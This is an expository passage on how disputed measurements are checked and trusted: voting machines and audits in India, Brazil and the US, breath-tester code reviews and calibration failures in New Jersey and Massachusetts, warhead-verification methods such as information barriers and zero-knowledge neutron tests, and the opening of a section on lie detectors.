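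On April 26, 2024, during a general election, India's Supreme Court refused to order a return to paper ballots or a count of every paper slip. The judges saw no grounds in the record for suspecting the machines and thought that hand counting on such a scale would cause delay and errors. They did introduce a new check, which lets candidates who finish second or third request an examination of the program memory in 5 percent of the machines in each assembly segment. Candidates must apply within seven days of the result. The manufacturers' engineers examine the machines, and the candidate pays but gets a refund if the engineers find tampering.

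The commission's first procedure was another mock poll. The Association for Democratic Reforms, which had brought the case, reasonably objected that this did not examine the memory. In May 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a revised procedure in which the engineers also certify that the program is the original one. The commission reported that all the machines checked in Maharashtra that summer had passed.

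Few candidates have asked for the check lately. After the spring 2026 state elections, there were reportedly four requests from Tamil Nadu and none from West Bengal, Assam, Kerala or Puducherry (The Pioneer, *BJP Targets Opposition Over EVM Allegations*, 2026). A spokesman for the BJP, India's governing party, said this proved that the opposition did not believe its own accusations. That may be partly true, but a candidate who distrusts the manufacturer also has little reason to pay its engineers to inspect their own product. In late July, an election officer in Chennai described an examination under way there as purely a test of reliability (News Today, *EVM reliability test underway, Says Election Officer Sameeran*, 2026).

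In June 2026 a fire in Kolkata destroyed thousands of stored voting machines and paper-trail units, which can no longer be examined. A state minister said it did not look like a normal fire and that investigators were considering sabotage, as Sengupta (2026) reported in *Bengal*.

In November The Reporters' Collective, a group of journalists, compared official records from 530 constituencies in the 2024 elections. In 32 contests the number of votes cast did not match the number counted on the machines. In 19 other constituencies officials had entered "zero" or "nil" for the number of people who came to vote, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Vote Count Mismatches Found In 51 Seats In 2024 Polls* (2026). Those entries are obviously clerical errors. Some of the mismatches may be harmless too, because officials sometimes set aside a machine with uncleared mock votes if it can't affect who wins.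 But ballot accounting is supposed to catch and explain such differences at the time, and journalists found these two years later.

Ordinary mistakes can change who is declared the winner. In August 2025 India's Supreme Court had the machines from a 2022 village election in Haryana recounted on its premises, and the recount showed that the declared loser had won by 51 votes. The machine count was correct, but an official had mixed up the candidates' totals at one polling station.

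### Why some machines survived

The seriousness of the flaws does not explain which countries kept their machines. Researchers manipulated how Dutch, Brazilian and Indian machines behaved, and Ireland scrapped its machines even though its commission had commented favorably on the hardware.

The burden of proof explains more of the difference in outcomes. The Irish government stopped its move to electronic voting because its experts could not confirm the system was accurate, and the German court asked whether citizens could check the count. In both countries, doubt counted against the machine. The Indian and Brazilian courts expected challengers to bring evidence of actual fraud, which is very hard to get from a machine they may not freely examine. Brazil's machines would fail the German test today, and Germany might still be using its Nedap machines if its court had applied the Indian rule,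 since nobody had shown that one had miscounted.

Who controls access also matters. Dutch towns owned their machines, so campaigners needed only one town willing to lend them machines and another willing to sell them some. India's Election Commission controls all of the country's machines. Brazil's electoral court admits far more people, but it decides what they may do and rules on their complaints.

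Returning to paper would also be harder in Brazil and India than in the Netherlands and Germany. The Dutch and Germans vote in few contests at a time and can count by hand overnight. Brazilians chose candidates for six seats and offices in October 2026, and about 640 million Indians voted in 2024. Both countries also adopted machines partly to stop fraud with paper ballots. In India, gangs had seized polling stations and stuffed the ballot boxes. The German court's confidence in paper depends on orderly polling stations, which not every country can assume. This is the best argument for keeping the machines, though it supports machines with a paper trail at least as well as those without one.

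Defenders of these machines often point out that opposition parties keep winning on them. Bolsonaro lost as Brazil's sitting president, and India's governing party regularly loses state elections. These results are reasonable evidence that the machines aren't permanently rigged for one side, but they are little help in judging whether a particular close seat went to the right candidate.

Years of use without controversy are poor evidence that a voting machine is secure. Dutch voters used electronic machines for more than a decade with hardly any public controversy, until somebody took one apart. India already prints paper slips, and it could settle much of the remaining doubt by counting more of them when a seat is close or a sample doesn't match the machine count. Brazil lets more people inspect its software before an election than India does, but it would have to change its machines to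 offer a recount.

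## Does checking the count make people believe it?

American voters' confidence in a count depends much more on who won than on how carefully anyone checked it. So surveys and experiments only weakly support the argument, often made by election officials, that audits and paper ballots raise public confidence. But audits have convinced some officials and legislators who wanted a different result, and some ways of presenting a check persuade ordinary voters better than others.

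### Confidence among winners and losers

The Pew Research Center surveys voters after national elections. The table combines figures from Pew's *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (2024) with 2026 figures from *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026). In each pair, the first number is for people who voted for Democrats and the second for people who voted for Republicans.

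| Voters at least somewhat positive about | 2020 (Biden won) | 2024 (Trump won) | 2026 (Democrats gained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running of elections nationwide | 94% / 21% | 84% / 93% | 97% / 63% |
| The count of their own vote | 97% / 72% | 89% / 96% | 98% / 81% |
| The count of polling-place votes | 98% / 64% | 86% / 94% | 97% / 76% |
| The count of mailed votes | 95% / 19% | 78% / 72% | 94% / 44% |

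Republican and Democratic voters' confidence in how elections were run nationwide differed by 73 points in 2020, 9 points in 2024 and 34 points in 2026. The winning side was more confident each time. Morning Consult's *Trust in elections increased in 2024 especially among Republicans* found that trust fell more among Republicans after the 2020 election (32 points) than among Democrats after the 2024 one (18 points). Winning doesn't fully explain the gap, though. Republicans took the House of Representatives in 2022, yet their voters were 43 points less likely than Democratic voters to say that elections had gone well.

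Voters also trust the count more when it is closer to them. In 2026, 94 percent of voters said the election had gone well in their own community, and 83 percent said so of the whole country. Bowman (2026) reports in *Will votes be counted accurately?* that for more than 20 years, about 90 percent of voters have had confidence in the count of their own vote and about 80 percent in the count of everyone else's votes. If voters are right about their own communities, they are too pessimistic about the rest of the country, because it is made up of other voters' communities.

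The quality of the checks doesn't easily explain the figures for mailed ballots. These ballots are among the easiest to audit, but Republicans trust them least. Voting by mail raises fair questions about who filled in a ballot and who handled it on the way, but those questions were much the same in 2020, 2024 and 2026, while Republican confidence rose from 19 percent to 72 percent and then fell to 44 percent.

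Confidence before an election also depends on who is in power. *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections' fairness and accuracy?* (Daniller, 2026) compares Pew surveys from four election years. Paperless machines almost disappeared over those years, but neither party's confidence rose steadily. In April 2020, with Trump in office, 75 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats expected a fair and accurate election. In August 2022, under Biden, 46 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats did. By July 2026 the figures were 55 and 58 percent, so the party gap had nearly closed, mostly because Democrats had lost confidence. *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a similar drop among Democratic voters, from 75 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in October 2026.

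The best evidence on the 2026 election is States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, in which the same 1,222 people answered questions in late October and again in mid-November. The share who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47 to 54 percent. Among Democrats it rose from 56 to 73 percent, but the share of Republicans with little or no confidence also rose, from 34 to 39 percent.

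Voting went fairly smoothly that year, which Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) attributes partly to paper ballots. But only Democrats became more confident, and a smooth election should have reassured both parties. The big audits can't explain the change either, because the second round of questions ended on November 16, before Georgia had finished its record audit and before Colorado had announced the result of its own.

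### What experiments found

Surveys like these can't separate the effect of an audit from everything else that happens in an election, but an experiment can, because the researchers decide at random who hears about the audit.

In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) told 2,000 Americans that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some heard nothing more. Others heard that an audit had confirmed the winner, and some of these also heard that the audit had changed the vote count by 0.02 percent or by 1 percent.

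Hearing only about the audit had no measurable effect. People who also heard an exact figure were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but no more confident that the election was accurate and secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. What people heard explained less than 1 percent of the variation in their answers.

The 1 percent discrepancy raised confidence about as much as the 0.02 percent one. That is worrying because a 1 percent error could easily change the winner in a race as close as Georgia's in 2020. Participants seem to have found a precise number reassuring without considering whether it was small enough.

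In a second experiment, the same people read about pairs of counties whose audits differed in several ways, and chose the county whose result they trusted more. Posting the audit results publicly raised trust the most, and withholding them lowered it the most. People also preferred audits of 10 percent of the ballots to audits of 1 percent, and audits by an outside contractor to audits by election officials. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 miscounted ballots made no consistent difference, which should reassure officials who, like Colorado's, publish every small discrepancy.

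The preference for large samples is a problem for risk-limiting audits, which can confirm a statewide race like the 2026 Texas Senate election with a few hundred ballots. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) tested this with 105 Americans and found that they felt less confident once they knew how many ballots such an audit had checked. Officials may therefore have to choose between the sample size that is statistically necessary and a larger one that voters find more convincing. Georgia's audit of a million ballots was inefficient, but it may be easier to believe.

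Earlier and later studies are a little more encouraging. Jaffe and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Traugott and Conrad in which learning about an audit increased trust. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment in which some people saw a graphic about a real local audit and others saw one about recycling. The audit graphics, whether they described the process, the results or both, raised confidence in elections in the place that had held the audit, but not elsewhere.

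Explanations from officials can help too. *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization* reports that after 2020, many state and local officials began recording videos about how they run elections. UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication* reported an experiment with 10,000 Americans in which a brief message helped maintain trust when results came late. Suttmann-Lea and Merivaki (2022), in *The Impact of Voter Education on Voter Confidence*, found higher confidence in states whose officials put more resources into voter education in 2020. Those states may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

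Who runs the election also affects trust. In *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period*, Espinoza (2025) found that people who read that officials were recruiting military veterans as election workers expected less fraud, even though the announcement gave them no new way to check the count.

There is little evidence of how long these effects last. Jaffe and colleagues measured confidence in the same survey in which people read about the audit, so the small effect they found might have vanished by the next day. The effect of winning lasts longer. States United Democracy Center found that in November 2026, Republicans were still more confident than they had been before Trump's victory two years earlier.

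Open-source software seems to have no comparable experiment behind it, only Adida's experience and some anecdotes from New Hampshire.

### The 2020 election

The aftermath of the 2020 presidential election was the strongest test of whether evidence changes minds. By then almost 95 percent of ballots were on paper that officials could audit, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Nov 2021 Election Integrity Survey* (2021), and states carried out more audits than ever. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues later compiled the results in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (2025) and found that the count was accurate. Yet a year after the election, many of Trump's voters still did not trust the result.

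Georgia's full hand count answered the claim that machines had switched votes there, at least in tallying the paper ballots, but it could not refute other accusations. During the count, Trump called it meaningless because it did not recheck the signatures on mail-ballot envelopes. State investigators then examined more than 15,000 envelopes in Cobb County and found no fraudulent ballots. By then the dispute had shifted to other claims, and the FBI was still investigating the election in 2026.

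In Antrim County, Michigan, the accusation started with a real error. The first unofficial results showed Joe Biden about 3,000 votes ahead in a strongly Republican county. Officials had changed some ballot designs in October without updating all the scanners, and the county's central computer then credited votes to the wrong candidates. Officials soon noticed the mistake, and the corrected results put Donald Trump about 3,800 votes ahead. In December a hand count of all the ballots changed his lead by only 12 votes.

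The correction was about as good as one can be, because it identified the cause and anyone could compare the paper ballots with the new totals. But three days before the hand count, a group working for the other side in a lawsuit had published a report saying Dominion had designed its machines to produce errors. Trump promoted the report, and many people who heard about the switched totals probably never heard about the recount.

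Some people did change their minds, or at least resisted pressure to reach the popular conclusion. Raffensperger, a Republican who had supported Trump, certified Biden's win in Georgia the day after the hand count ended. In 2021 a committee of Michigan's Republican-led Senate found no evidence of widespread fraud and called pursuing the Antrim theories further "a complete waste of time". Unlike most voters, these officials had access to the evidence, a duty to examine it and a reputation at stake.

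Trump's lawyers and several guests and hosts on Fox News accused Dominion of rigging the 2020 election, and Dominion sued Fox for defamation. In March 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that the statements about the company were false, and in April Fox settled for $787.5 million. Fox acknowledged the ruling but did not have to apologize on the air. The case did not settle whether Dominion's machines were secure, and Halderman and Springall's report on their flaws did not become public until two months after the settlement.

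The settlement had no visible effect on what Republicans believed. In CNN's polls, 63 percent of Republicans and people leaning toward the party said early in 2023 that Biden had not won legitimately. In August, four months after the settlement, 69 percent said so.

In October 2025 Scott Leiendecker, a former Republican election official and the founder of an electronic poll book company, bought Dominion and renamed it Liberty Vote. He promised American ownership and an emphasis on paper ballots. The new name may help the company with its critics, but the sale itself did not change the machines in Georgia's polling places.

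Republican confidence eventually recovered, but only after Trump won. In October 2024, about 2 in 10 Republicans were highly confident that the coming presidential vote would be counted correctly nationwide. After his victory, about 6 in 10 were, according to Associated Press' *Republicans’ trust in accuracy of U.S. elections jumps after Trump’s win* (2025). Four years of recounts, audits and court rulings had not restored that confidence. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think US elections are fair* calls such a large swing in trust troubling, with good reason, because confidence that returns with a win can disappear with a loss.

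### Arizona's partisan review

In 2021 Arizona's Republican-led Senate ordered a review of about 2.1 million ballots from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. Representatives of both parties had already hand-counted a sample of the ballots and found no discrepancies. The Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a small Florida company with no experience in election audits. Its chief executive had promoted claims that the election was stolen. The Senate paid $150,000, and private donors, mainly groups that made similar claims, gave more than $5 million.

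Cyber Ninjas was an outside contractor, the kind of auditor that participants in the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues preferred, but an outsider can also have a stake in the result. Its review had none of the features that let people rely on an audit without trusting the auditor. Cyber Ninjas changed its procedures after the count had begun, whereas a risk-limiting audit follows a rule known in advance. Workers examined the paper for bamboo fibers to test a rumor that forged ballots had come from Asia. The company fought in court to keep its records private, so outsiders could not repeat its work.

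The review also broke the chain of custody, which makes any later check of the equipment or evidence harder. Arizona's secretary of state said that nobody could be sure the machines were still safe after the contractors had handled them, and the county replaced them for nearly $3 million.

The review nevertheless found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than the official count. This ought to have been persuasive, because the reviewers had every reason to want the opposite result. But they also questioned thousands of ballots in their report, including about 23,000 from people who might have moved, and Trump said the report proved fraud. The county answered that voters may legally move in many of these cases and that the company had relied on a poor commercial database. People who wanted to keep doubting the election could ignore the count and cite the rest of the report.

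### Reports of switched votes in 2026

In October 2026, it was Democrats who suspected the voting machines. Stella Parton's complaint about a touchscreen in Nashville was one of many from Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas, according to the Associated Press article *Reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (2026). Most came from counties that use the ExpressVote, a ballot-marking device from ES&S. Posts about the complaints got tens of thousands of likes, shares and views. Officials said there were no more complaints than in earlier years.

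Voters in these cases had generally seen something real. An old touchscreen can lose its calibration and highlight the name next to the one the voter touched. A voter who says that the machine picked the wrong candidate may be right, but wrong to suspect that someone intended it. One man in Kendall County, Texas, accepted that his mother-in-law might have touched the wrong spot, and she was able to vote as she wished. He still concluded that people were "jacking with our elections."

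The official replies varied in quality. In Williamson County, Tennessee, the election administrator reported no discrepancies in the equipment and said that people from each party would examine any device that raised questions. Roberts (2026) reported in *Polling place concerns* that Nashville officials advised voters to check their paper ballots. That was the most useful reply because it gave voters something to do and made them more likely to catch a real misprint.

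Kendall County's administrator said that voters' touches were to blame "100% of the time" and called the complaints part of an attempt to scare voters away. She could not have known that about every case. An official who is certain before an inspection gives doubters a reason to ignore its result, and may discourage other voters from reporting problems.

These rumors come from whichever side expects to be cheated. Nissenbaum cites similar claims from voters of both parties in Mississippi in 2019 and in Georgia and Illinois in 2024. In Bexar County, Texas, a voter reported having to press hard to select James Talarico, who later won the state's Senate race by 12 points. After a win like that, his supporters have little reason to pursue the complaint, although the screen may still have been faulty.

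### Why some checks persuade and others don't

If confidence depended only on wanting to win, it should rise and fall by similar amounts in both parties, and audits should make little difference. The jumps among Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026 fit this explanation, but it does not explain why the gap between the parties was eight times as large after the 2020 election as after the 2024 election.

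The behavior of party leaders explains that difference better. Trump refused to accept his defeat in 2020, while Kamala Harris conceded the day after hers. Trump had also attacked mail voting in particular, the method in which Republicans have the least confidence. *Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* reports an experiment conducted after the 2018 midterms. Reading fraud claims lowered confidence in elections, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, and corrections from mainstream news sources did not measurably restore it. If this explanation is right, a concession speech increases trust more than an audit does, and a leader of the losing party is the best person to present an audit's results.

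Leaders can't be the only influence on trust, since the 2026 touchscreen rumors began with ordinary voters. Voters may also trust people they know or can imagine knowing, such as a neighbor at the polling place or a veteran who volunteers. That would explain why they trust their local count more than the national one. It also suggests that local observers would reassure them more than a distant expert would. But it can't explain the large swings in trust between elections, because voters' neighbors don't change much in that time.

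If some people distrust a count because they can't follow it, we would expect them to prefer hand counts, large samples and published results to statistics and cryptography. The experiments and the German court's ruling support this to some extent. The main evidence against it is Georgia's 2020 count. Georgia counted every ballot by hand, which is about as easy to understand as a check can be, and many Republicans still rejected the outcome. A check probably has to be understandable to persuade a suspicious person, but that clearly isn't enough.

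The most likely explanation is that most voters never examine the evidence. Jaffe and colleagues found that about half of their participants did not know how many states audit elections, and that most Republicans thought officials miscounted more than 5 percent of ballots. By comparison, the mismatch rate in Georgia's 2026 audit was 0.02 percent. People who know little about audits have to judge the count by other signs, and the easiest to see are who won and how a leader reacted.

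### Should exposing flaws lower trust?

News about security flaws does lower trust. Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *How Cybersecurity Fears Affect Confidence in Voting Systems*, showed realistic but fictional news reports to more than 3,000 voters around the 2024 election. Reports of cyberattacks reduced trust in the election among supporters of both parties, most of all among those who had lost. Even a report about an attack on the power grid had this effect. Among people who had voted on a digital machine, belief in an accurate count fell by nearly twice as much as among those who had voted by mail. (They had not been assigned their voting method at random, so other differences may explain part of this.)

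Researchers who kept quiet about flaws would protect bad machines along with good ones. Dutch voters had been wrong to trust their Nedap machines, and Americans who lost confidence in paperless ones were responding correctly.

An attack on a power company is almost no evidence that a ballot count is wrong, and a flaw in a scanner is weak evidence against a result that people have confirmed by hand. Researchers who report a flaw can reduce this kind of harm by also explaining whether anyone has used it and whether the paper ballots would reveal its use. In their letter of November 2020, 59 computer scientists did roughly this, and earlier warnings about voting machines gave their reassurance some authority.

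Officials probably risk losing more public confidence by being secretive than by publishing small errors. The larger problem is getting voters to base their confidence on how well the count was checked. Voters should trust an audited paper count more than an unaudited electronic one, whoever wins, but American surveys show little sign that many do.

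## How are breath testers and warhead detectors checked?

A police breath tester and a warhead detector both produce readings that one party may have good reason to dispute. A driver can lose a license over a breath test, and a government may suspect that its rival dismantled a fake warhead and kept the real one. Neither reading can be checked with anything like a recount of paper ballots, because the driver's breath is gone after the test and no country will let a rival look inside its warheads.

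### What a breath tester measures

Alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs. A breath tester measures the alcohol in exhaled air and multiplies it by a fixed ratio, commonly 2,100 to 1, to estimate the concentration in the blood. The true ratio varies from person to person. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted evidence that using 2,100 underestimates blood alcohol for the vast majority of people and overestimates it for a few. In New Jersey, a result of 0.08 percent is enough by itself to convict a driver.

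The machine in that case, the Alcotest 7110 from the manufacturer Draeger, measures every breath in two ways. It shines infrared light through the sample to see how much the alcohol absorbs, and a fuel cell turns some of the alcohol into an electric current. A test runs as follows:

1. An officer watches the driver for 20 minutes, so that alcohol left in the mouth does not inflate the reading.
2. The machine measures vapor from a solution with a known concentration of 0.10 percent. If the reading is not between 0.095 and 0.105, the test stops.
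3. The driver blows twice, at least two minutes apart, which gives four readings.
4. If the readings differ too much, the driver blows a third time.
5. The machine measures the known solution again.
6. It prints all the readings and reports the lowest acceptable one without its third decimal, so 0.089 becomes 0.08.

The known solution does the same job as the test deck that election officials run through a scanner. But officials run the deck before election day, while the breath tester measures the solution minutes before and after the driver's breath, so the check would probably catch a sensor that had failed the previous night.

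The check is weaker against dishonest software, which could detect the reference sample just as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. The check also works only if the solution has the stated strength.

### The source code review in New Jersey

Twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged the Alcotest breath tester, and its manufacturer, Draeger, refused to show them the source code. Even the state had limited rights to examine the machines it had bought, because its contract prohibited reverse engineering, according to Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*.

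A retired judge heard four months of testimony and in February 2007 found the machine reliable, although the drivers' experts had not seen the code. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a review of the code because the drivers' constitutional rights were at stake and Draeger had by then joined the case. It did so despite finding considerable merit in the argument that how a machine works matters little if it keeps measuring known samples correctly. The two sides could not agree on a reviewer, so each hired its own software firm.

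The firms reached different conclusions. The drivers' expert reported thousands of programming errors and called the code too flawed to trust. Draeger and the state answered that most of these were matters of style. The court agreed, since nobody had shown that they produced wrong results. Three findings were more specific:

- **A lost reading.** When a driver blew three times, the machine had six readings but memory for only four, and it could overlook the second fuel-cell reading. Suppose the second breath reads 0.084 and 0.079, the third reads 0.083 and 0.082, and the first is too far off to use. The machine should report 0.07, but it could report 0.08, which is enough to convict. Draeger's own expert found this error.
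- **A disabled safeguard.** Draeger had switched off a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. Most of the experts thought such an error would freeze the machine, not produce a false result.
- **An undisclosed correction.** Fuel cells read too low as they age, so the software could raise their readings by up to a quarter of the gap between the two methods. With an infrared reading of 0.100 and a fuel-cell reading of 0.092, the second could become 0.094. The court accepted the correction as sound, but it undercut Draeger's claim that the two measurements were completely independent.

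Neither firm had noticed the fuel-cell correction, which a Draeger programmer revealed near the end of his testimony. This is discouraging for source code review, because both firms had the code and a strong reason to study it.

The drivers were right that testing with known samples was not enough. The software lost the reading after the measurements, when it chose among the results of three breaths, so measuring a known solution could not have exposed the mistake.

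Another serious problem was a setting that the state had chosen deliberately. A lower court had misstated how far apart a driver's readings could be, and the state had Draeger double the limit to match, although the head of the state's forensic laboratory knew the court's arithmetic was wrong. After the change, third tests almost disappeared. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, a driver's readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086, so under the proper limit all four should lie between 0.081 and 0.091. The 0.080 reading is outside that range, and the court barred prosecutors from using such a result to prove that a driver was over the legal limit.

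In March 2008 the court approved the machine on several conditions. The state had to correct the software and recalibrate every six months instead of once a year. Only Draeger could change the code, each printout had to show the software version, and the public had to receive detailed notice of any revision. Draeger had to offer training to defense lawyers and their experts. Prosecutors had to give each driver twelve kinds of document about the machine, its reference solutions and its thermometers, and the officer who ran the test had to be available for questioning.

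The court could also salvage many earlier results, because the printouts listed every reading and officials could redo the arithmetic. This is the closest a breath test comes to a recount, but it can't reveal errors in the readings themselves.

Five years later, drivers' lawyers complained that the state had not revised the software or built the searchable database of results that the court wanted. The court found that the database met its order and again called the test reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

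### When the laboratory is at fault

New Jersey's next big failure was in calibration rather than code. The amount of alcohol in the vapor depends on the temperature of the reference solution, so technicians must check it with a thermometer traceable to a national standard. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court excluded results from machines whose calibration had skipped this check. More than 20,000 people had taken tests on those machines. A reference sample is useful only if someone has verified it independently of the machine and, ideally, of the people who run it.

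Massachusetts had similar trouble with a newer model, the Alcotest 9510. In February 2017, Judge Robert Brennan ruled on a challenge covering more than 500 cases. *Decision casts doubt on ‘thousands’ of OUI cases* (Murphy, 2017) reports that Brennan found the State Police's Office of Alcohol Testing had not used a scientifically reliable method to certify the machines between June 2012 and September 2014. Until then, the office had no written procedure for certifying them. Brennan excluded results from that period unless prosecutors could show that the office had calibrated the particular machine properly.

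It then emerged that the office had withheld calibration worksheets, including some that could have helped drivers, in violation of court orders, according to the defense argument described in *SJC takes up lingering questions on ‘unreliable’ breath tests*. The Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* recounts a settlement in which the office agreed to seek accreditation and open more of its records, and the state agreed to pay for notices to more than 27,000 defendants. Prosecutors wanted the exclusion of results to end in August 2017, according to the court's order in *Commonwealth v. Ananias* (2019). The judge extended it to April 18, 2019, covering almost eight years of tests.

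In 2023 Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court (SJC), ruled in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* that about 27,000 defendants had been denied due process. Those who ask to undo a conviction don't have to prove the government's misconduct again. A judge must still hold a hearing before letting a driver withdraw a guilty plea, according to *SJC* (2025). Massachusetts still uses the machine, and its *Breath Test Operator's Manual* (2026) requires a reference sample between the driver's two breaths.

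Laboratory practice put far more results in doubt than faulty code did. The lost reading could affect only drivers who blew three times, perhaps 5 percent of them under the proper limit, while the calibration failures in the two states affected almost 50,000 people. Nobody knows how many of their readings were wrong, because the breath samples are gone and the records that would have supported the readings were missing, unreliable or withheld.

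### Why a warhead is harder to inspect

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). Such treaties focused on missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. A treaty to dismantle warheads would need a way to confirm that each one was real. No country has yet tried this under an arms control agreement with another, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026).

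The country that owns the warhead, called the host, fears that a measurement will reveal the warhead's design. Rivals could use the details to find weaknesses, and other countries could use them to build bombs. It is also widely argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing such information, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026). The inspector fears that the host will present a fake warhead or supply a detector rigged to approve anything. But a detector supplied by the inspector might secretly record the design.

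New START's rules for inspection equipment show how hard it is to satisfy both sides. Inspectors who supplied the equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, and the host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it. The host also stored it between uses, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). These rules protected the host's secrets well but gave the host many chances to tamper with the equipment.

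Inspectors also need a reference warhead to compare others with, and no laboratory can supply one. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one proposal, in which inspectors arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. A host is unlikely to keep fakes on the missiles it relies on for defense, so inspectors can trust this reference warhead without knowing what is in it, provided nobody swaps it on the way to the test.

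### Equipment that both sides can trust

An information barrier is electronics or software that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail." It hides the warhead's design, but both sides must trust the barrier. Modern chips contain millions of parts too small to check one by one. Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no barrier had won wide acceptance after almost thirty years of research.

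One prototype warhead detector uses the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The chip's designers did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to sabotage it for that purpose. Both sides still have to check the software that the prototype runs.

Random selection is another safeguard. The inspector supplies *n* copies of the equipment, and the host takes apart all but two, which the parties then use. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at no more than 2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent with ten copies. That is the chance that two rigged copies both escape disassembly. A single rigged copy would escape 20 percent of the time, so the 2 percent limit holds only if cheating requires both copies in use to be rigged.

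### Measurements that hide the secret

Some physicists avoid recording a warhead's secret design in the first place. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) fired neutrons through objects at tubes of gel, where some neutrons left visible bubbles. The pattern of bubbles would normally reveal what was inside an object, so the host secretly puts bubbles in each tube beforehand.

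Suppose the two sides agree on 1,200 bubbles per tube, and at one position a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700. The host starts that tube with 500 bubbles. A real warhead brings it to 1,200, and every other tube also ends at about 1,200, just as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector learns only that the warhead matches. A fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 800 bubbles brings the tube to 1,300.

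A dishonest host could prepare the tubes to match a fake, so the inspector randomly assigns the sets of tubes to the reference warhead and the others. If there are ten warheads including the reference, and the measurement misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, a cheating host succeeds at most 19 percent of the time. Repeating the test lowers that figure. A host caught this way may also reveal part of a design, which further discourages cheating.

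The team tested the idea on aluminum and steel cubes. The matching arrangement gave a flat result, and three of the four altered arrangements were clearly different. The fourth, with one aluminum cube in place of a steel one, was harder to distinguish. A genuine object would look that unusual about 1.3 percent of the time, so inspectors would want to repeat the test.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used a different neutron beam and encrypted the measurement physically. The host puts a foil of undisclosed composition in the beam, so the inspector sees only the combined effect of foil and warhead but can still compare two warheads measured through the same foil.

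Kowitt and colleagues combined such a foil with an information barrier that has no software. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, each big enough to X-ray or test individually, and only 15 carry the raw signal. It counts neutrons in two agreed time windows, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in only one of them. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a billion tries.

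This experiment demonstrates the circuit well, but it is far from a warhead inspection. The researchers used simple plates at opposite extremes of enrichment, and left out data from days when the neutron source was unstable. They have not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape. Inspectors would also have to authenticate the detector, the cables and the neutron source.

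### How much certainty is enough?

Governments must decide how much doubt to accept, and better physics would not settle that. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) describes both numbers as political judgments in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on applying the lessons of arms control to AI. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Daley adds that opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. Losing candidates can do the same with every imaginable attack on a voting machine.

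Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to raise suspicions early and, where possible, in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. This can work when two governments have to convince each other, but an election office has to convince millions of voters, many of whom would take a private settlement as evidence of a cover-up.

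## How well do lie detectors work, and what better ones are proposed?

A technician can check a breath tester with a solution of known alcohol content, but no equivalent sample exists for checking a lie detector. Lie detectors measure something that sometimes accompanies lying, such as sweating or a change in blood flow in the brain. An examiner or a computer program then infers whether the person was lying. Several methods do better than chance in the laboratory, but none is known to be accurate enough to pick out a few liars from a large group of mostly honest people.

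Even a perfect lie detector would not show whether a statement was true. Suppose a poll worker says that a scanner switched votes. A hand count of the paper ballots would test her claim, but the detector would test only whether she believes it, so she would pass if she were sincere but mistaken. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review from the US National Academies, points out that people may also believe they are lying when what they say is true.

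Knowing what someone believes can still be useful. A programmer may be the only person who knows whether she hid something in a voting machine's code, and an honest answer from her could save months of searching.

### What each method measures

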